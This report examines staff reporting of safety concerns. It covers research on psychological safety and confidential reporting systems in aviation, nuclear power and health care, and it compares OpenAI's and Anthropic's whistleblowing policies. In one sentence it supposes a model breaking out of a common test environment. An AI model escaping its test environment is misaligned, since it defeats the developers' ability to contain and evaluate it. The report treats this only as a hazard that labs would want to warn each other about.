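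Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. Errors found only because someone volunteered them correlated with coaching at 0.79. For errors that the chart reviews also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

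With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows how many errors each unit really made, so the study can't show that open units are safer. But the study is a good reason for the head of a lab not to be reassured by a team that never reports a problem.

For the later study of 51 teams, Edmondson surveyed 427 people at an office-furniture manufacturer. They rated seven statements about psychological safety, such as "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues." They also rated their team's learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and questioning assumptions. Team averages on the two measures correlated at 0.80. When managers outside the team rated its learning behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.60.

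The lower figure is more trustworthy, because someone who likes their team may rate it highly on everything. Neither figure shows which came first, since the survey ran only once. Edmondson suggests that the effect may run both ways, because when someone takes a small risk and nobody punishes them, the team feels safer the next time.

About 39% of the variation in people's answers on psychological safety was between teams in the same company, so a lab-wide average could hide a team where nobody will contradict the lead.

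### How much managers matter

Detert and Burris, who later argued against anonymous feedback, studied a restaurant chain in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and about speaking up at work, and followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Of the leadership behaviours they measured, openness to input was most consistently related to employees speaking up. Psychological safety accounted for at least part of the link.

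The effects were modest. In the first study, leaders' behaviour explained an extra 6% of the variation in how much people spoke up. In the second, it explained 2% after the researchers accounted for how much people had spoken up before. Detert and Burris think the effect may be larger in industries where it is harder to change jobs. In the second study, the effect was stronger for people whose bosses rated them as better performers, so an approachable research lead might hear often from the team's top performers and still miss what a struggling junior evaluator has noticed.

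The wider literature has similar results. Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.31 between psychological safety and voice, based on eight samples and 4,758 people. This corresponds to about 10% of the variation in voice. Teams with better relationships with their leaders also had more psychological safety, but the correlation was 0.44 when the same people rated both and only 0.15 when different people did. Much of managers' apparent influence may therefore come from contented employees giving high ratings to everything.

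In *See something, say something*, Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined 49 studies with 50,856 participants and likewise found that people spoke up more about safety concerns where leaders and colleagues supported safety. These studies concern workplace safety, where the danger is usually more familiar than an AI model's unexpected ability.

Better statistics can't fully solve the measurement problem. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu et al., 2024) covers 217 studies, all of which relied on people's own accounts rather than observations of their behavior.

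### Experiments with managers

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran an experiment to test whether changing what managers do makes staff feel safer. The study took place at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. They randomly divided 684 teams into three groups and analysed the 544 that completed the surveys before and after. Managers in two of the groups received emails urging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings, along with a one-page guide. One group's guide encouraged managers to ask about each person's needs and aspirations, and the other group's encouraged them to ask what was getting in the way of each person's work. Managers in the third group received no advice.

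Castro's thesis, published under the name Fernandez Castro, gives the effects after about six weeks, in points on a 100-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Guide on personal needs | Guide on obstacles to work |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, all teams | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| Teams that started in the lowest third | +4.9* | +1.0 |
| Teams that started in the middle third | +0.6 | +2.9* |
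| Teams that started in the highest third | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Feeling free to speak one's mind in the wider company | +0.1 | −1.2 |

The average gain of 1.7 points is small, but sending a few emails takes little effort. The larger gain in the least safe teams is encouraging, though Fernandez Castro treats the subgroup results as exploratory.

The last row is the most relevant to a lab. It comes from the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences", which is close to what someone with a safety concern needs to believe. The team-level questions were milder and covered sharing feedback with colleagues and valuing different perspectives. The intervention may not have changed how people felt about the company beyond their team, or it may have been too weak to affect serious fears anywhere. The researchers did not measure whether anyone raised a problem or whether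 the gain lasted.

Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, tested two ways for leaders to show that they welcome criticism. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism the leaders had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. Sharing criticism did not damage the leaders' reputation for competence.

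Interviews two years after the experiment suggested why asking for feedback hadn't worked. Some leaders became defensive when they heard the answers, or took no visible action, and staff stopped taking the requests seriously. Leaders who had shared criticism of themselves found it harder to stop because they had committed publicly, and their staff responded with more honest feedback. To try this, a head of research could open a release meeting by describing a safety judgement they got wrong and what a colleague said about it.

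Managers also need the power to act on what they hear. *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013), a study of 136 restaurants, found that the relationship between speaking up and staff leaving depended on whether managers seemed able and willing to make changes. A lab that invites objections after irrevocably committing to a release date may lose some of the people who object.

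### Practices a lab can use

The experiments tested gentle changes in how managers talk to staff. A lab can also build disagreement into its procedures. The experiments did not test the practices below, so the case for them rests mostly on what is known about employee silence.

A dissent memo is a short, signed statement of why its author thinks a decision is wrong. The person responsible for the decision has to answer it in writing before the decision takes effect, and both documents go to someone who can overrule that person. Nuclear regulators have a similar formal process. The memo's author may still lose the argument, but will know that someone considered it.

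Memos are particularly useful for judgement disputes, because the two sides can look for a test on which their predictions differ. In the earlier dispute between an engineer and the head of safety, a year without an incident would barely have helped an outsider to choose between them. Suppose that after exchanging memos they agree to try a harder version of the disputed test. The engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will cross the lab's danger threshold, and the head of safety thinks there is a 10% chance. If it does cross, an outsider who started at 50% should now think the engineer's view is much more likely to be right:

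0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

If the model stays below the threshold, the probability falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The outsider would learn far more from one day of testing than from a year of waiting. The executive would still have to decide whether a 1% risk is acceptable, but would have a better estimate of the risk. The engineer and the head of safety could find such a test through an anonymous web form, but it would probably take them much longer.

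Memos are less suitable for early signs of a hazard. An evaluator with one strange result may not have an argument yet, and a formal document could reinforce the unspoken rule that people need solid data before they speak. A lab could accept three-sentence memos that end in a question.

In an objection round, everyone who worked on a model's tests writes down their most serious objection to the release before seeing anyone else's. Edmondson cites earlier research showing that groups mostly discuss information their members already have in common, so a worrying result that only one evaluator has seen may not come up. To identify hazards, each person could name a result they can't explain.

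A round also means that nobody has to object first. Suppose three testers have doubts. One would speak up only after one colleague had, and the other two only after two colleagues had. In an open discussion, none of them starts, so the executive hears no objections. If all three answer honestly in a written round, the executive receives three. However, the answers have names on them, so a frightened tester may write something harmless. The round has to happen while there is still time to act. If repeating a test takes 24 hours, a round on the evening before the release is too late.

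Because an assigned critic's job is to argue against the release, colleagues have less reason to take the criticism personally, and the critic doesn't have to break an unspoken rule against embarrassing the boss. This suits disputes over judgement, where the evidence is already known and someone needs to make the unpopular case. But the team may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and people with real doubts may leave them to the critic. A critic also can't raise a hazard that an evaluator has never mentioned.

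A practice from the furniture factory may work better for hazards. When workers in one team that Edmondson studied doubted the quality of a part, they would ask people outside the team whether they saw a problem with it, without revealing their concern. An evaluator could similarly show a colleague the model's raw answers without saying what seemed odd. If the colleague notices the same behaviour unprompted, that is better evidence than if the colleague had been told about it and agreed.

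A lab can also give staff the right to take an objection past their manager. Detert and Trevino (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, used 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational to examine how immediate supervisors and more senior leaders affect whether employees speak up. An approachable team lead may not be enough if staff fear the director above. The right to escalate is useful when a manager has dismissed a hazard or is a party to the dispute. Many people will still feel that going over their boss's head is improper. The lab could spare them that decision by automatically sending any memo still unresolved after two days to the next level.

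### When open reporting breaks down

All of these practices depend on leaders who want to hear objections, so they are weakest when the concern is about the leaders themselves. If a researcher thinks the chief executive is misleading the board about test results, sending the chief executive a memo is useless. Trust within a team may not help either. In one product-development team that Edmondson studied, some members did not want to question their assignment because they worried about "getting their hands slapped by management". Such a concern needs to go to someone whom the executives can't dismiss or overrule.

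Deadlines are another weak point. Edmondson notes that learning behaviour "consumes time without assurance of results", and time is shortest just before a release, when a safety objection matters most. A lab could protect the objection round by requiring it in its safety framework. A manager who skipped it would then be breaking a rule, which is much easier to report and investigate than general impatience with criticism.

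A visible punishment can also undo years of encouragement. If people feel safer each time a colleague takes a risk and nothing bad happens, they will probably feel less safe when a colleague objects to a release and then loses a project. This is an inference, since Edmondson's survey did not follow teams over time, but it fits what interviewees in other studies said about learning from what happened to others. Even if managers move the objector for an unrelated reason, the rest of the team may see it as punishment if no one explains the move.

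Edmondson suspected that teams with little psychological safety tend to stay that way, because members don't voice their worries about the team and so nobody fixes the problem. A policy of open speech helps these teams less than others, even though they have the greatest need for it.

### Whether an anonymous channel weakens open speech

The evidence that anonymous channels reduce open reporting comes mainly from Kaplan and Schultz's hypothetical fraud cases, in which a hotline made students less willing to tell management. Detert and Burris argue that offering anonymity signals danger, which would explain this result. A simpler possible explanation is that some people prefer a hotline when they have one. In the case about misreported test results, which is closest to a lab's problems, the hotline barely changed students' willingness to tell management.

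There is also evidence that anonymity can support open speech. At Sandoz, an outside agency ran the staff surveys and gave the company only team averages, and only for teams with at least five responses. Fernandez Castro says this was meant to encourage candid answers. Sandoz was trying to build open teams and relied on these anonymous answers to learn which teams weren't open. The teams with the lowest scores gained the most from the guide on personal needs. A lab could use such a survey to find the managers who most need help, but it would learn little about any particular safety problem.

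But the hospital study suggests that confidentiality can't make up for a manager whom staff fear. Staff could submit confidential written reports, yet those in units with poorly rated managers still seem to have volunteered fewer errors. The study covered only eight units, and confidential reporting is not the same as anonymous reporting. Still, a new web form may not get a lab's most fearful teams to report concerns.

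The invented numbers from the start of the report give a rough idea of how much diversion a lab can tolerate. They put the chance of a fix at 0.60 for a named report and 0.35 for an anonymous one. Each person who switches from named to anonymous reporting therefore reduces the expected number of fixes by 0.25, and each person who would otherwise have stayed silent adds 0.35. With these numbers, the channel is worth having if it brings in more than five new reporters for every seven it diverts.

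The balance is different for judgement disputes, where an argument is much harder to continue anonymously. If an anonymous objection had a 0.10 chance of changing the decision, diverting a named objector to the channel would lower that person's chance of changing it by 0.50, while each new objector would add 0.10. The channel would have to bring in more than five new objectors for every one it diverted to help overall. This is a good reason to send most disputes through memos and objection rounds, and to present the anonymous channel as a fallback for people who can't safely use them.

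These sums leave out people who say less in meetings because they worry that a colleague will report them anonymously. The sums also treat all teams alike. In a team where nobody objects openly, the channel has no open objections to replace, so any useful report it brings in is a gain.

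## Confidential reporting in aviation, nuclear power and health care

Industries in which one mistake can kill many people have mostly preferred confidential reporting to anonymous reporting, so that the recipient can call a pilot, nuclear worker or nurse back with questions. The results are mixed. The best-known programme, in US aviation, receives around ten thousand reports a month and has helped to fix many hazards, but years of reports about close calls near one Washington airport did not prevent a collision there in January 2025.

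### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

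The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked the space agency NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has expertise in human error but no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

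NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how the system handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends in a form, online or by post. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate part of the form called the ID strip.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Department of Justice and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and send both to the FAA. In these cases they leave the names in.
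3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organization with the authority to fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the ID strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove any other identifying details and destroy the original report. Some of the edited reports go into a public database.

NASA's aviation reporting system is confidential, although the FAA also uses the word "anonymity" for it. NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to ask questions, and afterwards nobody there can look it up. The database also hides where incidents happened, so many reports give the location as a fictional "Airport ZZZ". According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

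Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension when four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the past five years.
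- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned ID strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Some people therefore report mainly to protect themselves, but an honest account of a mistake is useful whatever the motive. The waiver helps much less when someone wants to report their employer, because that person may have no FAA penalty to avoid and the waiver doesn't stop the employer from retaliating.

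ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly average reached 11,000 in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports do not get a detailed follow-up. Linda Connell, who directed the system until 2018, told InvestigateWest that its staff fully processed only 20% of reports. Full processing included contacting the reporter.

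Some alerts have led to fixes. In 2023, after one alert, a representative of Los Angeles airport said the airport would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activities during critical parts of a flight.

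NASA chose these examples, so they can't show how often an alert works. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA doesn't verify the reports and has no authority to order repairs. NASA also calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports is a poor substitute for that figure. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded many flights, so the fall doesn't suggest that flying had become safer.

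### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines plane collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026) presented the NTSB's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter was on a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude would have been only about 75 feet below a plane on that approach.

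People who worked there had noticed the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that section of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that higher management never explained why it didn't adopt the change. The group also proposed marking collision "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA rejected this because its charting rules limited hotspots to ground traffic.

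The FAA's confidential reporting programme for air traffic staff received 520 formal reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. In a separate programme, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.

The airport's controllers said they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns through their programme. But other FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. According to the Washington Examiner, the NTSB's board heard that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Some staff may well have withheld information out of fear, but the FAA already had enough to act on. The warnings got through at least the first two of the five steps from noticing a problem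 to fixing it, and failed at a later step.

One reason was how the FAA reviewed its data. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally search for voluntary reports about the same events. But a helicopter could follow the rules and still pass dangerously close to a plane. A compliance team at an AI lab could similarly overlook a report of a dangerous ability that the lab's safety framework doesn't mention.

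In the Army, by contrast, the safety manager of the brigade that operated the helicopter said nobody had filed a report about a near midair collision in the area. Yet from January 2018 to February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of a plane. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

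The FAA removed the section of the route from its charts about six weeks after the collision, which suggests the change had been feasible all along. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists the FAA's failure to act on local controllers' recommendations among the problems behind the accident, so making the controllers' reports more anonymous would have done little to help.

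### Boeing's Speak Up programme

Boeing's Speak Up programme is closer to what an AI lab would have, because the company investigates reports about itself. The programme accepts both anonymous and confidential reports on safety, quality and compliance.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The following month, a group of experts set up under a 2020 law published a review of Boeing's safety culture. The review found a disconnect between senior managers and employees, according to Jobs & Hire's *Boeing Intensifying its Quality, Safety, Compliance Efforts* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that two employees who had argued with their supervisors over safety for six months were afraid to use Speak Up, Boeing's reporting channel, because they thought the company would ignore them. Boeing called their allegations unsubstantiated.

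Boeing employees asked for more confidentiality and more information about what happened to their reports, according to the company's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The company gave each reporter a private page that shows the status of their report. It also barred the reporter's direct manager from being assigned to handle it.

Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) states that reports rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with the same months of 2023. The increase for the whole of 2024 was 220%, and by 2025 the number of reports had nearly quadrupled from its 2023 level.

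The timing makes it hard to credit the new features with most of this increase. Suppose Boeing had received 100 reports in 2023, spread evenly over the year. It would have received at least 100 in the first two months of 2024 and at most 220 in the other ten, so the monthly rate would have fallen from at least 50 to at most 22. Reporting therefore probably peaked right after the accident, before Boeing had made most of its changes. Boeing attributed the early surge to its efforts to encourage reporting, but employees had also just seen on the news what a missed defect could do. Reports rose by less than 25% from 2024 to 2025.

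Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 said the rise meant employees were "more comfortable raising issues". It could also mean that they were finding more problems or paying more attention to them. Boeing's public account of Speak Up doesn't include the number of reports that led to a fix.

A survey of Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf is more informative, because it includes people who never reported anything. The share who felt that someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Boeing sent the 2024 survey to more than 900 people, and 67% replied. Those who had experienced interference may have been less willing to answer, and the decline began before the 2024 accident. Even so, a fall in the share of employees who say they experienced interference is better evidence of improvement than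 a rise in reports, which can have many causes. These employees also have their own ombudsperson, a confidential contact who reports twice a year to a committee of Boeing's board.

### Regulators and dissenters in nuclear power

A worker at a US nuclear plant can take a safety concern directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls such reports allegations. The NRC prefers to know who the worker is so that it can ask questions and write back with its findings. It generally keeps the worker's name confidential and also accepts anonymous allegations. The programme backs up the "safety conscious work environment" described earlier, which the NRC expects plant owners to maintain.

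NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* records between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, far fewer than the reports ASRS receives. The count at a single plant can also change sharply from year to year. The St. Lucie plant in Florida had 4 allegations in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025, according to NRC figures. At the Vogtle site in Georgia, where two new reactors were nearing completion, NRC data show that allegations from workers and anonymous sources fell from 28 in 2022 to 5 in 2023. The end of construction, when thousands of workers leave a site, is a more obvious explanation for that drop than a sudden improvement in safety.

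The NRC publishes the number of allegations and, each month, updates lists of those it has substantiated, those that led to regulatory action, and those alleging discrimination, its term for retaliation. Outsiders can therefore see what results from allegations.

NRC staff can raise disputes over judgement through the "differing professional opinion" process mentioned earlier. The dissenter sets out the disagreement in writing, under their own name. A small panel reviews it, including someone chosen from names the dissenter suggested. A senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal.

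Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that, given new information about nearby earthquake faults, the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner could show that it was safe. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014 and then his appeal. The process took more than a year, but unlike the Washington controllers, Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had to engage with the technical details. Nobody can yet say whether the NRC made the right decision, because no major earthquake has tested the plant.

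### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in England

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) mainly raise concerns with a designated person rather than through a hotline. After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review by the lawyer Robert Francis recommended that every NHS organization appoint someone whom staff could approach with concerns. These people are now called Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. A guardian passes the concern to someone who can deal with it and checks that the staff member hears back. The guardian usually knows who is speaking but keeps the name confidential if asked.

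The National Guardian's Office, which was set up to train and support the guardians, counted more than 32,000 cases in 2023–24. About one in ten was anonymous, compared with 55% in the median organization in NAVEX's hotline data. People may be more willing to give their names to someone they can meet, or those who most want anonymity may avoid guardians altogether.

In about 4% of the cases, or around 1,300, the person said they had suffered for speaking up, which the NHS calls detriment. The true figure could be higher, because harm may come long after a guardian has closed the case, and someone who has suffered for speaking up may not want to speak up again.

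Fewer than one in five cases received by NHS guardians in England involved patient safety or the quality of care. Bad behaviour by colleagues and concerns about staff wellbeing were more common. The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people, so guardians received roughly two cases for every hundred staff. At the same rates, a lab with 2,000 employees would get about 40 cases a year. Perhaps 8 of the 40 would be about the safety of its models, and perhaps 4 of the 40 would be anonymous. These are rough estimates because a lab is very different from a hospital, but a general-purpose guardian would probably spend most of their time on matters other than safety.

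In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office, and the government said it would do so. The local guardians were to remain, but they work for the organizations whose problems they hear about. Without an outside body to train them and compare their results, it could be harder to tell when a hospital is ignoring its guardian.

### What an AI lab could copy

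| Programme | Who receives reports | Protection | Feedback to the reporter | Evidence of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which can't punish pilots | NASA removes names; FAA waives some penalties | A receipt, and sometimes a phone call | Individual fixes after alerts |
| Boeing Speak Up | The company, but not the reporter's direct manager | Confidential or anonymous reporting | Status updates on a private page | Boeing publishes growth in reports, not fixes |
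| NRC allegations | The regulator | The NRC generally keeps names confidential | A letter with the findings | Monthly lists of substantiated allegations and regulatory action |
| NRC differing opinions | A panel and a senior NRC manager | A formal right to dissent by name | A written decision, with a right of appeal | Decisions in individual cases |
| NHS guardians | A guardian who works for the organization | Confidentiality if asked | The guardian follows up in person | National figures count cases, not fixes |

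A lab could copy several of these features by itself. A confidential intermediary could ask the reporter every question that might be needed, then destroy the record of the reporter's name. This would avoid much of the delay in the earlier example, where an investigator waited a day and a half for an anonymous engineer to log back in. However, the intermediary would have to act much faster than NASA's analysts, because five working days is too long if the lab plans to release the model on Friday.

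The FAA's waiver would also be easy to adapt. A lab could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake, such as running a test with the wrong settings, within perhaps two days. A shorter deadline than the FAA's ten days makes sense because the lab may be about to make a decision based on the test. The waiver would exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's does, so an executive who ordered staff to skip the test could not use it to escape punishment.

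A lab could adopt Boeing's status page, its rule that keeps reports away from the reporter's manager, and its ombudsperson with direct access to the board. The NRC's panel is a good model for disputes about acceptable risk, particularly because the dissenter can suggest one of its members. A lab's panel would need to take days instead of a year, which probably means choosing possible members before any dispute arises.

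Other features depend on an outside regulator. NASA's promise of confidentiality is valuable largely because the FAA has agreed not to ask for the names or use the reports against pilots. A lab can hire an outside firm to receive reports, but the lab still decides whom to promote and dismiss, and it can't promise that a government agency will waive a penalty. The NRC can send inspectors into a plant and penalize its owner, which gives managers good reason not to ignore a concern. An internal ombudsman has that kind of influence only if the board provides it.

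A shared industry body could solve the problem ASRS was created to solve. If one lab finds that a model can break out of a common type of test environment, other labs may be about to run the same test, and at present they might learn of the danger only if the first lab chooses to tell them. A body like ASRS could send them a warning without names. But replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" protects pilots because there are thousands of airports. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a reader who knows the field may be able to guess which lab a warning came from. Labs would also worry about giving away trade secrets.

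AI labs can't match aviation's volume of reports either. Thousands of crews fly similar approaches every day, so NASA may hear about a confusing chart from several of them before anyone crashes. A lab that gets eight safety reports a year can't wait for a pattern and has to investigate each serious report properly. Its test logs and records of how its models behave are comparable to the FAA's radar data, and someone should check them against what staff report. In Washington, the FAA had both reports and radar data but kept them largely apart.

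The Washington case also shows why a lab should decide in advance who has to answer a warning. The working group's proposals to move the helicopter route could go unanswered for years because nobody had to accept or reject them by a deadline. For serious hazard reports, a lab could use the rule suggested earlier for dissent memos, which would require a named executive to fix the problem or answer in writing before release.

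## The channels at frontier AI labs and the laws that require them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their staff can report safety problems anonymously. Neither set of rules requires an executive to answer a serious warning about a model before the company releases it. California law sets a minimum standard for the largest labs, but it doesn't require this either.

### OpenAI's two procedures

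OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It divides their concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is behaviour that breaks the law or company policy, such as fraud or harassment. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include gaps in its launch process, weak safeguards and new risks from a model's abilities, so the category covers rule breaches, hazards and disputes over judgement.

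Staff can take either kind of concern to the Compliance team, or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI opened in 2024. Compliance manages the line and can use it to ask an anonymous reporter questions. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". If so, the line meets the strict definition of an anonymous channel, unless someone recognizes the reporter from the details in the report. But staff have to take the company's word for this, and the Right to Warn signatories had asked for anonymity they could verify.

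OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

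None of these deadlines apply to safety concerns. Compliance and "relevant subject matter experts" check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision involving the appropriate people. Otherwise they can take the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises on the risks of new models) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but sets no deadline for doing so.

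OpenAI would rather staff raised safety concerns in research meetings and launch discussions, because evaluating and resolving a concern "can be a high context endeavor". That justifies involving engineers, since technical disagreements usually take several rounds of argument, but it doesn't justify having no deadline. Compliance can acknowledge even a highly technical report within two days, and a warning about next week's release needs a faster answer than most fraud cases.

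A skipped test could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. If a manager deliberately cancelled a required test, the reporter could expect an investigator and an update within 30 days. If the team tested the wrong model by mistake, the report might get only the informal review. Either way, the model hasn't been tested, and the reporter often won't know whether the failure was deliberate.

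The informal review suits some disputes over judgement, because Compliance can check whether the right people have heard an engineer's argument. But if they have, Compliance can close the matter without anyone answering the argument. The nuclear regulator's process for differing opinions goes further, because the dissenter gets a written decision and can appeal.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone, which is close to what many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish someone for reporting a concern could easily describe the punishment that way.

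The current rules are still an improvement for people with safety concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), concerns that didn't involve misconduct went to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team that had made the disputed decision. OpenAI offered feedback only to people who gave their names, and only case by case. AIWI welcomed the central role that OpenAI has since given to Compliance, partly because it had worried about conflicts of interest in the legal team. It also noted that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside the company.

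### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic's published anonymous channel covers fewer concerns than OpenAI's, but the company commits to investigating reports. Staff can report possible noncompliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary safety framework, by name or anonymously. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it substantiates, and document the report and the findings. The board gets quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic notifies the board promptly.

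Anthropic's anonymous reports come in through NAVEX, the hotline company whose data appeared earlier, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). At that time they went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and decides what the policy means. Someone who thought a release had broken the policy could therefore have been reporting it to the person who approved it.

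Anthropic has since reduced this problem. In December 2025, reports about the officer's behaviour went to the company's president. Staff can now choose who receives any report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An outside firm also reviews about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the RSP's main procedures. The review could show whether the company investigates reports as promised, if the reviewers choose to look at that.

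In February 2026, Anthropic added a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. This could help an evaluator who isn't sure whether a skipped step breaks a rule. But Anthropic's promises to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply to reports, so an employee who wants the board to hear about a problem should probably file one, even after a helpful inquiry.

The main limit is on what someone can report anonymously. Anthropic lists three channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for violations of the RSP. It mentions confidentiality protections for all three but describes only the last as anonymous. An evaluator who finds a danger that the RSP doesn't cover would apparently have to use the forum or talk to a manager,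 as would a researcher who thinks the company has followed all its rules and is still taking too much risk.

Some disputes do fall under the RSP, because Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and has committed to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses a significant risk. A researcher can point to a broken commitment if they believe a report conceals that Anthropic holds this view, but not if they believe the company has honestly underestimated the risk.

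Anthropic also shares the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which should make some concerns safer to report. If one of them complains anonymously that the public version leaves out something important, each of them starts with at most a 0.5% chance of being the author. In the earlier example, where 12 people knew about a project, the figure was 8%.

### What outsiders can see at other labs

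Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one by December 2025, according to AIWI. AIWI's comparison did not include Microsoft.

An unpublished policy may be a good one, but employees who look it up on a lab's internal site may leave a record of doing so. OpenAI publishes its policy, so its employees can read it at home, on a personal device, before deciding whether to report anything.

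AIWI's ratings cover only transparency, and AIWI points out that they do not measure the quality of a system or the culture around it. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy and the second by publishing figures on how staff use the channel and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had reached the first level, Anthropic had partly done so, and no AI company had reached the second.

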